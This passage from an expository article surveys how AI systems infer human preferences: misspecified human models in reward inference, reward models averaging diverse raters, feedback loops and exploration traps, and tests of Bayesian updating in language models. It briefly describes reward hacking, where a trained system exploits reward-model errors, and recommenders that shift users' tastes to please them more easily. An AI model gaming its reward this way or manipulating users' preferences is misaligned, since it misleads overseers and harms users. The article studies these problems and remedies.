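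Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how large such errors are. It uses a distance between reward functions that ignores differences due to shaping and scale. This distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all plans in the same order, and it is at most 1. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

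People who are nearly indifferent show how this can happen. Suppose someone values salad 0.05 more than pastry, and a slight habit adds 0.1 to the pull of pastry. They then choose pastry 51.2% of the time instead of 48.8%, a change few tests would detect, but the inferred preference reverses. This is the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores how strongly the person cares, yet someone given pastry instead of salad loses only 0.05 per lunch. A large value on this measure shows that the learner has the ranking wrong, but the harm also depends on the stakes.

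### A worst case and a bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any assumed human model and any data set, there is a true human model that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in KL divergence but gives the inferred reward function a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

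In a worked example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one pick. Only people whose values lie at one extreme are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick a number within a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is small enough, this quirk hardly changes their overall behavior, but it makes the observed pick strong evidence of extreme values. A learner that doesn't know about the quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence between the quirk and the data unlikely in practice.

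They then prove a bound for human models that are strongly log-concave with a constant c. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of any action curves downwards as the reward parameters change. An action that has become less attractive as some reward grows can't become more attractive again as it grows further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and the assumed human model.

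The average is over the situations the person actually meets. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it seems natural. The bound also helps only if the human model is already nearly right. For the person with the pastry habit, the KL divergence is 0.339 and the squared error is about 2.9 (1.694²). This error is within the theorem's bound and is large enough to reverse the preference.

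Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when a person is more short-sighted than the learner assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.8, and an assumed one of 0.9, their bound is 20, which guarantees very little.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or were short-sighted. In a lunar lander game, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the lander game and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved the learner's human model step by step from near-optimal play towards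 the imitation policy, the reward error fell steadily.

Each of these experiments inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the improved human model came from the same policy that generated the data. A designer who doesn't know which bias is missing can't improve a model this directly. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that they measure error by ordinary distance. By that measure, a faint preference for pastry is very close to a faint preference for salad, although the two rank the options in opposite order.

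Simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that how well a learner infers a person's rewards depends more on whether it assumes the right type of bias than on which bias the person has. In random decision problems and a driving task, a learner that always assumed people were Boltzmann-rational did much worse than one that used the correct type of bias, and this gap was much larger than the differences between biases. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

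People also change while the learner watches them. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumed that their behaviour follows a fixed rule. Someone still finding out which canteen dishes they like violates this assumption, and their early choices reveal less about their values than their later choices do.

### Options the person never considered

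Every human model also assumes a set of options from which the person chose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. (This is the computer scientist Rachel Freedman, not the statistician behind the counterexamples.)

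The researchers simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds, and varied which routes the person and the robot considered possible. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew which routes the person considered possible. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, so being wrong about the person's options often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean loss was much higher for one type, in which only the robot considered the best route, and the person and the robot each had further options that the other lacked. The worst losses for this type were about ten times those for the most similar types.

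They also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would give the same demonstration either way, and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, the expected loss is zero, though the robot's mistake can still leave an individual worse off.

In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might after hearing the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot inferred that lava wasn't very bad. This error reduced the reward by 0.67, compared with the 2 that the goal was worth. The robot's beliefs were also less certain than they should have been, so a wrong model doesn't always produce overconfidence.

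A robot can detect that it has assumed the wrong set of options if the person does something outside that set. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on a safe default. The robot gets no such warning if the set includes options the person doesn't have.

A person may also not pay attention to everything that matters while teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it passes to people. A standard learner would misread this inattention, for example by inferring that distance from people hardly matters.

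Their robot uses an existing method to identify features that the demonstrations covered poorly. It revises its prior by keeping its beliefs about the well-taught features and discarding those about the neglected ones. It then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to look at. In simulations with a robot arm and ten initial demonstrations, the revised prior did up to 30.8% better than the usual way of choosing questions when the robot could ask only a few. A user study found that the revised prior and the explanations each helped significantly. The approach works only if the robot has the relevant feature on its list and detects that the person neglected it.

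### Raters who want different things

Companies that train language models on human comparisons usually fit one score per answer, as if all the raters had the same preferences. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but that the model doesn't record, such as who is rating. They showed in 2023 that when there is hidden context and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by the average share of comparisons they win.

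The proof is short for the Bradley-Terry model. Let s_i be the score of option i, and let p_ij be the share of raters who prefer option i to option j. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every i,

sum over j of 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) = sum over j of p_ij.

The left side is the expected number of rivals that option i beats under the model, and the right side is the number it really beats. The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate.

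Suppose 60% of diners like pastry best, then salad, then soup. The other 40% are allergic to the nuts in the pastry, and rank salad first, soup second and pastry last.

| Option | Wins against pastry | Wins against salad | Wins against soup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Pastry | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soup | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores salad highest, which seems a good choice for a group that includes people with allergies. But salad comes out ahead only because the canteen also offers soup, which is nobody's first choice. Without soup, pastry beats salad by 60% to 40%, and the model scores pastry 0.41 higher. The scores also don't reflect how much is at stake, so a mild liking for pastry counts as much as an allergic reaction to it.

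With all three options, checking how well the scores fit the data can reveal the problem. The best-fitting scores predict that pastry beats salad in about 42% of comparisons, but it actually wins 60%. With only two options, a single score difference fits the data perfectly, so the comparisons can't show that there are two groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. An option whose scores vary widely probably pleases some raters and harms others. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless.

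Errors in a reward model matter more once a developer trains a system to score well on it. The system can then find answers that score well but that people judge to be poor, such as answers that are repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this problem, called reward hacking, as one of making decisions with a misspecified model. A reward model may predict the recorded comparisons well and still be unreliable for the unusual answers the system finds during training. Even without a systematic bias, choosing the answer with the highest score favours overrated answers. If a model scores 100 equally good answers with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average.

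## When the system's own actions shape the data

In most of the examples so far, the learner only watches a person choose lunch. A deployed system also acts on its beliefs. Suppose it starts with even odds on "prefers pastry" and "prefers salad", and takes over a diner's ordering once it is 95% sure which is true. Each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, so the system reaches that level when the diner has chosen one food four more times than the other, which takes about nine lunches on average. From then on, the diner eats what arrives and makes no more choices. Both hypotheses then predict the same data, so the odds stop changing.

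For about 3% of diners (about 33,000 in a million), the wrong food is the first to lead by four choices. The system then orders that food for them indefinitely and stays 97% sure that the food is right. Its prior, human model and arithmetic are all correct, and it is right for 97% of diners, as its confidence implies. Its beliefs about the others never converge to the truth because, by ordering for them, it no longer gets the data that could correct those beliefs.

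Miller's version of Doob's theorem requires independent draws from one distribution. A system doesn't get such data if it chooses its questions, affects people or observes them as they change, but some weaker guarantees still hold.

### A floor under the truth

Bengio and colleagues' lower bound on the posterior probability of the truth does not require the observations to be independent. Their proof tracks 1/p, where p is the learner's current probability for the true hypothesis. Under the true distribution, the expected value of 1/p after the next observation is at most its current value. This makes 1/p a supermartingale, like a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or worse than fair.

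Suppose a diner prefers pastry and a learner gives that preference a probability p of 50%, so that 1/p = 2. The diner has a 70% chance of choosing a pastry. That choice would raise p to 70% and lower 1/p to 1.43. Choosing a salad instead would lower p to 30% and raise 1/p to 3.33. The average value of 1/p after the choice is 0.7 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 3.33 = 2, the same as before.

In general, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/p by

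(learner's probability of the observation) / (true probability of the observation).

Averaging this under the true distribution cancels the true probabilities and leaves the sum of the learner's probabilities for everything that can really happen, which is at most 1. Each step uses probabilities given everything that came before, so the observations may depend on one another and on the system's past actions.

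An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 completes the proof. A supermartingale that is never negative has a chance of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k = 1/d gives the bound. With a prior of 0.01 and d = 0.05, 1/p starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, which would mean p had fallen to 0.0005.

The bound still holds when the system chooses its own questions. The system knows its rule for choosing, so the probability of asking a particular question is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule. But the system has to account for everything the choice depended on. If the canteen manager reports only the lunches that drew complaints, and the system treats them as a fair sample, none of its hypotheses describes the data and the bound no longer applies.

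The bound also allows the truth to stay improbable forever. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, two theories differ only about the first observation. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and gives that observation a 5% chance, its probability would drop to 0.0505% and stay there. That is almost exactly the floor set by the bound, so the bound can hardly be improved.

### Dependent data from a steady source

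In 2009, Shalizi proved a stronger result for data that depend on one another but behave regularly in the long run. His main assumption is that the truth's average log-likelihood advantage over each hypothesis, per observation, converges to a limit. This limit, called the divergence rate, replaces the KL divergence in Berk's theorem. If the prior also gives very complicated hypotheses little enough weight, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence rate, even if no hypothesis is true. The posterior probability of hypotheses with a clearly larger rate falls exponentially.

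Suppose the person who never has salad two days running chooses pastry at 4/7 of the lunches that follow a pastry, so they have pastry at 70% of lunches overall. A learner that assumes independent lunches uses only the totals, so it still converges to a value difference of 0.847. Its best hypothesis has a divergence rate of 0.133 per lunch from the person's actual behavior. If the designers added a hypothesis that described the pattern correctly, its odds against that best hypothesis would grow by a factor of almost 600,000 over 100 lunches.

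A divergence rate is a long-run average, so it leaves out anything that stops happening. If two theories differ only about the first observation and one of them is true, both have a divergence rate of zero. The same is true of both hypotheses about a diner whose lunches the system now orders. Shalizi's theorem therefore doesn't determine where the odds settle in these cases.

### Options the system stops trying

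Daniel Russo studied best-arm identification, in which a learner chooses which option to try next in order to find the best one. In 2016 he proved, for a broad class of models, that the posterior for an option's value converges to the truth if the learner tries that option infinitely often. If the learner tries it only finitely often, the posterior probability of every interval of possible values never shrinks to zero.

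In Thompson sampling, a popular rule for choosing actions, the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. A canteen system that is 95% sure that pastry is the better choice would serve salad about once in 20 lunches, and one that is 99.9% sure would serve it about once in 1,000. The system never stops testing, but it tests less often as it becomes surer. Russo showed that the probability it assigns to wrong answers falls only as a power of the number of trials. In his alternative, the learner spends half of its turns on a different option, which it finds by redrawing until something else comes out best. That probability then falls exponentially, but the diner gets what is probably the worse lunch about half the time.

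A system designed only to maximize results will often test less than this. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a shop that experiments with its prices to maximize profit has a positive probability of settling permanently on the wrong price. Once the shop is fairly sure which price is best, another experiment would cost more than the shop expects to gain from it.

### Priors that keep a belief from being tested

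Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) give an extreme example of this using AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. For any policy that a program can carry out, they construct a prior under which the agent follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny amount of reward. The prior gives a large weight to a world in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. It still gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one.

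A lunch system can fall into a mild version of this trap. Suppose pastry is worth 0.9 a day and salad 1, and each later day counts 1% less than the one before. The system assigns a 20% probability to a single salad driving the diner away for good. Serving pastry every day is worth 90 in total. Switching to salad is worth 100 if it does no harm and nothing if the diner leaves, so its expected value is 80. The system therefore serves pastry forever, although it is 80% sure that salad is harmless and better. What happens on pastry days is equally likely whether or not salad would drive the diner away, so the probability stays at 20%.

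The guarantees for countable sets of hypotheses all hold here. The true hypothesis keeps its probability of 80%, and the system's predictions for pastry days are as good as they could be, but it never learns what would have happened on a salad day.

Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter showed in 2016 that Thompson sampling escapes such traps. The lunch system would probably draw the harmless hypothesis within a few rounds and serve the salad. If the agent's hypotheses are countable and include the truth, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. If the salad really does drive the diner away, no later action can earn any reward, so the agent still counts as optimal.

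### Comparisons that leave something out

The data for a reward model can have gaps even when nobody is afraid of filling them. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao (2023) analysed how well picks between two options determine a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let x_i be the difference in features between the two options in comparison i, and define the matrix

Σ = (1/n) × sum over i of x_i x_iᵀ.

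If w is the true list of weights and ŵ the maximum likelihood estimate, then with high probability, and up to a small correction term,

(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ constant × (number of features) / n.

The left side weights an error by how much the comparisons vary in its direction. If they don't vary at all in some direction, the error there can be any size. Zhu and colleagues therefore need a coverage condition, which requires the features of the option one wants to choose to lie in directions where the comparisons vary enough. Designers can calculate the matrix from the questions before anybody answers them.

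Suppose diners choose between lunches in 1,000 pairs. In 990 pairs the lunches differ by one unit of sweetness, and in the other ten by one unit of spiciness. For a diner who is close to indifferent, the standard error is about 0.06 for the weight on sweetness and 0.63 for the weight on spiciness. The model will fit the recorded choices well, because spiciness matters in only 1% of them. But its score for a dish five units spicier than usual could easily be wrong by 3, enough to turn even odds into 20 to 1. A system that looks for the highest score is likely to find dishes whose scores are too high. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which choosing by the estimated score keeps failing no matter how many comparisons are collected, but scoring each option by the lowest value consistent with the data succeeds.

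A system that asks its own questions can fill these gaps if it knows where they are. Merker and colleagues' robot asks about the pair of movements for which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty the most. But it calculates this from its own beliefs, so if it has wrongly become sure that distance from people doesn't matter, it will expect to learn little by asking about distance. Merker and colleagues therefore reset the robot's beliefs about the neglected features before it starts asking.

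When the robot tells the person which features to look at, it also assumes that no other feature affects the person's choice. Under this assumption, a choice between two movements that match on the named features gives no information, even if the movements differ in other ways. If another feature does sway the person, the robot will attribute the choice to the wrong cause.

### Assuming that a consistent estimator exists

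Some recent analyses handle exploration and coverage together with a single assumption. In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023) study a system that acts repeatedly in an unknown environment and observes its rewards. They bound its Bayesian regret, which is the total reward it is expected to lose compared with a system that knew the environment, averaged over the prior. The bound grows roughly like the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

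The proof needs the posterior to converge to the true environment. To establish this, Moradipari and colleagues use a form of Doob's theorem that, like Schwartz's version for dependent data, requires a strongly consistent estimator instead of independence. Such an estimator is a rule that recovers the truth from the record as it grows. They assume that one exists, and explain that this assumption fails if two environments would produce the same distribution of records under Thompson sampling.

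They also assume that, in almost every environment, the best policy visits almost every combination of situation and action. This holds, for example, if all the policies sometimes act at random and every situation can follow every other. Under this assumption, a canteen that knew exactly what its diners wanted would still have to serve them dishes they hate now and then.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply the method to human feedback. In each round their system produces two courses of action, one from a fixed baseline and one from its current policy, and a person chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The system chooses the policy that maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for expected information. Qi and colleagues do not assume that good policies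 visit everything, but they assume outright that the posterior is consistent. Their proof uses the same theorem and the same kind of estimator.

The paper describes part of what its assumption covers. Earlier bounds depended on how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward, and the new one doesn't. If people chose at random regardless of the rewards, the posterior for the rewards would never change, so the assumption already excludes such people.

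Assuming a consistent posterior also rules out ambiguities that no amount of data can resolve. No estimator can detect a constant added to the reward of every step, so the assumption is, strictly speaking, false when the prior is spread over all reward functions. That ambiguity is harmless here because all courses of action in the paper's model have the same number of steps. But in a model with both values and habits, the same assumption would hide an ambiguity that matters, because it would take for granted that choices can separate the two.

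The assumption also hides how long convergence takes. Both bounds contain a constant for the period before the posterior is close enough to the truth, and neither paper gives a formula for it. Moradipari and colleagues warn that this constant can be the dominant term in practice. The estimator has to work with data the system itself collects, so assuming that such an estimator exists amounts to assuming that the system explores enough. Zhu and colleagues' coverage condition is more useful to a designer, who can see when it fails.

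### People who are still finding out what they like

Even when a system only watches a person, the person may be changing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, published in May 2026, considers a person who makes a series of choices and experiences the reward of each. A predictor sees only the choices and, after each one, has to estimate the rewards. The rewards are fixed, but how well the person knows them changes.

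In one version of the problem, we assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The predictor can then identify the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own total loss. If the person moves between different situations, the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

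The predictor can't learn how much the other options are worth. Someone who has pastry every day has no regret whether pastry is far better than everything else or all the dishes are equally good. Whatever method the predictor uses, its total error about the values grows in proportion to the number of lunches for at least one such person. The positive result is also modest, because repeating a person's last choice is only imitation, which value learning was meant to improve on.

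The other version assumes that the person applies the Boltzmann rule, with a known b, to their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. The predictor picks the reward values for which the rule would produce the choice frequencies seen so far. This works only if the person has chosen every option at least once. The predictor must also fix the sum of the values, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the frequencies. If the person's total estimation error over T choices grows like √T, then so does the predictor's total error, apart from a logarithmic factor. Its average error therefore shrinks to zero, though slowly if the person rarely chooses some of the options. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, a similar result for the KL divergence between predicted and ideal choices.

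Suppose a diner starts out indifferent, and at lunch t feels a difference of 0.847 × (1 − 1/√t) between pastry and salad. Given the expected frequencies, the predictor would estimate the difference at about 0.69 after 100 lunches and 0.83 after 10,000. The bias disappears, but no faster than the random error does. A Bayesian learner that assumed the diner fully knew their own values from the start would stay overconfident. Its 95% intervals would contain the true difference only about 88% of the time, however many lunches it observed.

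### Systems that change what people want

Neither version allows the predictor to affect the person. Suppose that people come to like what they are served, so that each pastry raises the value of pastry relative to salad by 0.01. A diner who starts with a slight preference for salad, of 0.1, has about a 40% chance of ending up with a system that orders pastry every day. After 100 days, pastry is worth 0.9 more to them than salad. If the system then checks by letting the diner choose again, the diner will choose pastry at 71% of lunches. A learner that assumes fixed values will treat this as confirmation that the diner preferred pastry all along, though that belief was false when the learner formed it.

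Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that alter what they predict. They showed that a model repeatedly retrained on data it helped produce converges to a stable point, provided that the data react weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. A model at a stable point is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might have done much better on the data that it would have produced. Designers who see this kind of convergence can conclude that the system's beliefs and the diner's habits now agree, but not whether the beliefs changed, the habits changed, or both.

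Recommender systems have the same difficulty on a larger scale, and a system rewarded for users' long-term satisfaction also has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy on simulated users whose tastes responded to what they saw. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then penalised shifts that went too far from an acceptable course, such as how tastes would have developed without the system's interference. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. The method depends on past data that show how people react to recommendations, so coverage matters here too.

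Somebody also has to decide which changes in a person's preferences are acceptable. In a later paper, from 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose preferences it can change. They found that every definition either rewards influence the person may not want or makes the system too cautious. If the canteen judges each lunch by the tastes a diner had on the first day, it can never help them learn to enjoy vegetables. If it judges by the tastes they end up with, it does best by teaching them to like whatever is easiest to serve.

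## Whether trained language models update as the theorems assume

The theorems describe a learner that keeps a probability for every hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule to all of them. A language model keeps no such list and instead outputs probabilities for the next word. What it has learned about people is held in the network's weights, which only training changes, and in the text of the current conversation. If a diner tells a chatbot about thirty lunches, the weights stay the same, and the model can adapt to the diner only through the text of the chat, a process researchers call in-context learning.

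### Why predicting the next word could produce Bayesian updating

Suppose developers train a network on the lunch records of many diners. Half the diners have pastry at 70% of lunches and the other half at 30%. The network scores well in training if it gives a high probability to whatever each diner eats next. Among records that begin with a pastry, the next lunch includes pastry in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, so the best prediction is 58%. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on the two kinds of diner predicts the same. The network can therefore learn to predict like a Bayesian without storing any hypotheses, and the mix of diners in the training data acts as its prior.

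*Everything Is Prediction* applies this reasoning to ordinary text, with hidden "concepts" in place of kinds of diner. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds that a Bayesian predictor is, by definition, the one that adapts fastest on average across the training tasks. But the argument assumes perfect training and new data that resemble the training data. Real networks are finite, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions, which is a different goal from predicting text.

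### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea using the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. Suppose a model sees 50 lunches, 35 of them with pastry. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the chance of pastry predicts a pastry next with probability 36/52, or 69%. The model then generates 100 more lunches, adding each one to the record before it generates the next, and repeats this many times from the same 50 lunches. The invented lunches contain no information about the diner, so the hundredth should still be a pastry in about 69% of the runs. If it is a pastry in 80% of them, the model's belief has drifted without any new evidence.

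Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 on coin tosses, normally distributed numbers and short descriptions of patients. After 50 real tosses, most models passed on runs of 25 generated tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common on runs of 100. With the normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient descriptions.

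Longer runs are harder because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step makes at least one error in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs.

Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as the models saw more tosses, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few.

A model can also pass the martingale test without learning anything. If a model always predicts pastry with probability 50%, its predictions never drift, but it doesn't learn that the diner prefers pastry. It behaves like a Bayesian whose prior assigns all probability to a single hypothesis.

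### How much the violations cost

When observations are independent draws from one distribution, their order doesn't affect a Bayesian's forecast, but it often affects a language model's. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating, but argue for asking how much accuracy is lost. They measure the loss by the KL divergence between the Bayesian's forecast and the model's. For yes-or-no observations, after 256 examples, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion (a bit is about 0.69 nats). They had mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' forecasts to avoid probabilities near zero. The forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies, especially when the models had seen few examples.

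These losses are small for a forecaster, but they can correspond to a larger error about values. A model that predicts pastry with probability 62% when the Bayesian predicts 70% also loses about 0.02 bits. Under the Boltzmann rule with b = 1, 62% means that pastry is worth 0.49 more than salad, and 70% means 0.85. The model's error of 0.36 is more than twice the standard deviation of an exact Bayesian's estimate after 256 lunches, which is about 0.14.

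In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. But on a set of commonsense questions, the settled probabilities gave the right answer only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Starting each run with five answers the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78%. Extra training to match early predictions to later ones also reduced the drift, though Kim and colleagues stress that a coherent model can still be badly calibrated.

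A model's beliefs can also change predictably while it reasons in writing. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fitted a line predicting the change in a model's belief from its initial belief. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 reasoned step by step, so the models tended to become surer of their initial beliefs. Independent errors in measuring the initial belief can't explain the positive slopes, because they would make the slope negative.

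The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for disputed value questions from a Reddit debating forum. At the higher slope, a belief that starts at 80% gains about six percentage points more per reasoning step than one that starts at 20%. The larger slope on value questions is a bad sign for value learning, because nobody has known answers to those questions to check the model against.

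### Newer models

Larger models tend to follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imran and colleagues in which agreement with Bayes' rule had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size across five families of models. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in conversations where evidence arrived over several turns. The larger models combined the evidence better, and their beliefs occasionally matched the exact posterior.

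But even large models depart from Bayesian updating. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judge cases in which prosecution or defence evidence arrived in stages. The order of the evidence affected every model's verdicts, even when the models were instructed to update like a Bayesian. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian early in a game but became less so as it went on. This decline matters because consistency theorems give their strongest guarantees for long records.

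Models update much more accurately when they can reason and run code. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built artificial worlds with invented kinds of protein and experiments, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The model had to infer the kind of protein from a given prior and a series of experimental results. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

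A language model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule can in principle handle thousands of observations without forgetting the early ones. However, Filbry and colleagues designed the worlds, so they know the correct rule for how the results arise. There is no such known rule for a diner's behavior, so the language model has to supply its own model of the human. If that model is wrong, the program will still apply it just as accurately.

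### Learning a user's preferences over several rounds

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how well language models infer a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the traveller has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 possible travellers after excluding the one with no preferences at all.

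With so few hypotheses, Qiu and colleagues could calculate the exact posterior, starting with equal probability on each. After each round, they tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
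| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's recommendations | 57% | 76% |

These language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But in these tests, the untrained models failed to converge. After five rounds, the best of them was only as accurate as the exact Bayesian was after one. Qiu and colleagues also tried thirty rounds, and instructions to reason step by step, but neither helped meaningfully. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

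Training on the exact Bayesian's recommendations helped more than training on the travellers' actual choices, although the Bayesian is often wrong in the early rounds. Qiu and colleagues think its best guesses teach a model to stay uncertain. The travellers' choices may also be noisier training data. After one round, many kinds of traveller are still possible, so the traveller's choice depends partly on facts the evidence doesn't yet reveal, while the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. With unlimited training data, both should produce the same predictions, by the argument about the two kinds of diner, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per user.

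Training Gemma on the Bayesian model's flight recommendations also improved its scores on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, decoded the two trained Gemma models' beliefs about the traveller from their internal activity and calculated the best recommendations from those beliefs. For the model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations, the calculated recommendations matched the exact Bayesian's 86% of the time, hardly more often than the model's own recommendations did (84%). For the model trained on the correct choices, the calculated recommendations matched 78% of the time and the model's own only 69%, so this model didn't fully use the beliefs it had encoded.

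Overwriting the first model's beliefs also changed its recommendations mostly as it should have, with 77% accuracy, compared with 52% for the other model and 50% by chance. So Bayesian training gave the model beliefs that affect its recommendations, and most of its remaining error comes from errors in those beliefs.

A system can also learn its prior from earlier users. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), users with hidden tastes choose between answers written in different styles. A method learned a prior over users from completed sessions, then adapted to each new user. It removed 44–48% of the excess regret from showing random pairs.

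### Reward models keep one answer

Training stores beliefs about people in the weights, most directly when developers fit a reward model to human comparisons. The result is a point estimate, a single set of scores with no record of which other sets fit the comparisons almost as well.

Some of the consistency results carry over to maximum likelihood. Suppose finitely many numbers determine the scores, the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and the comparisons cover all the features. Maximum likelihood then converges to the true score differences at the same rate as a posterior, because the posterior is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. If the formula is wrong, both generally converge to the closest hypothesis, as in Berk's theorem. Doob's theorem doesn't carry over, because it concerns averages over a prior. Schwartz's theorem doesn't either, because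 for the wavy densities that Bariletto and colleagues studied, maximum likelihood can fail to converge to the truth in cases where the posterior does.

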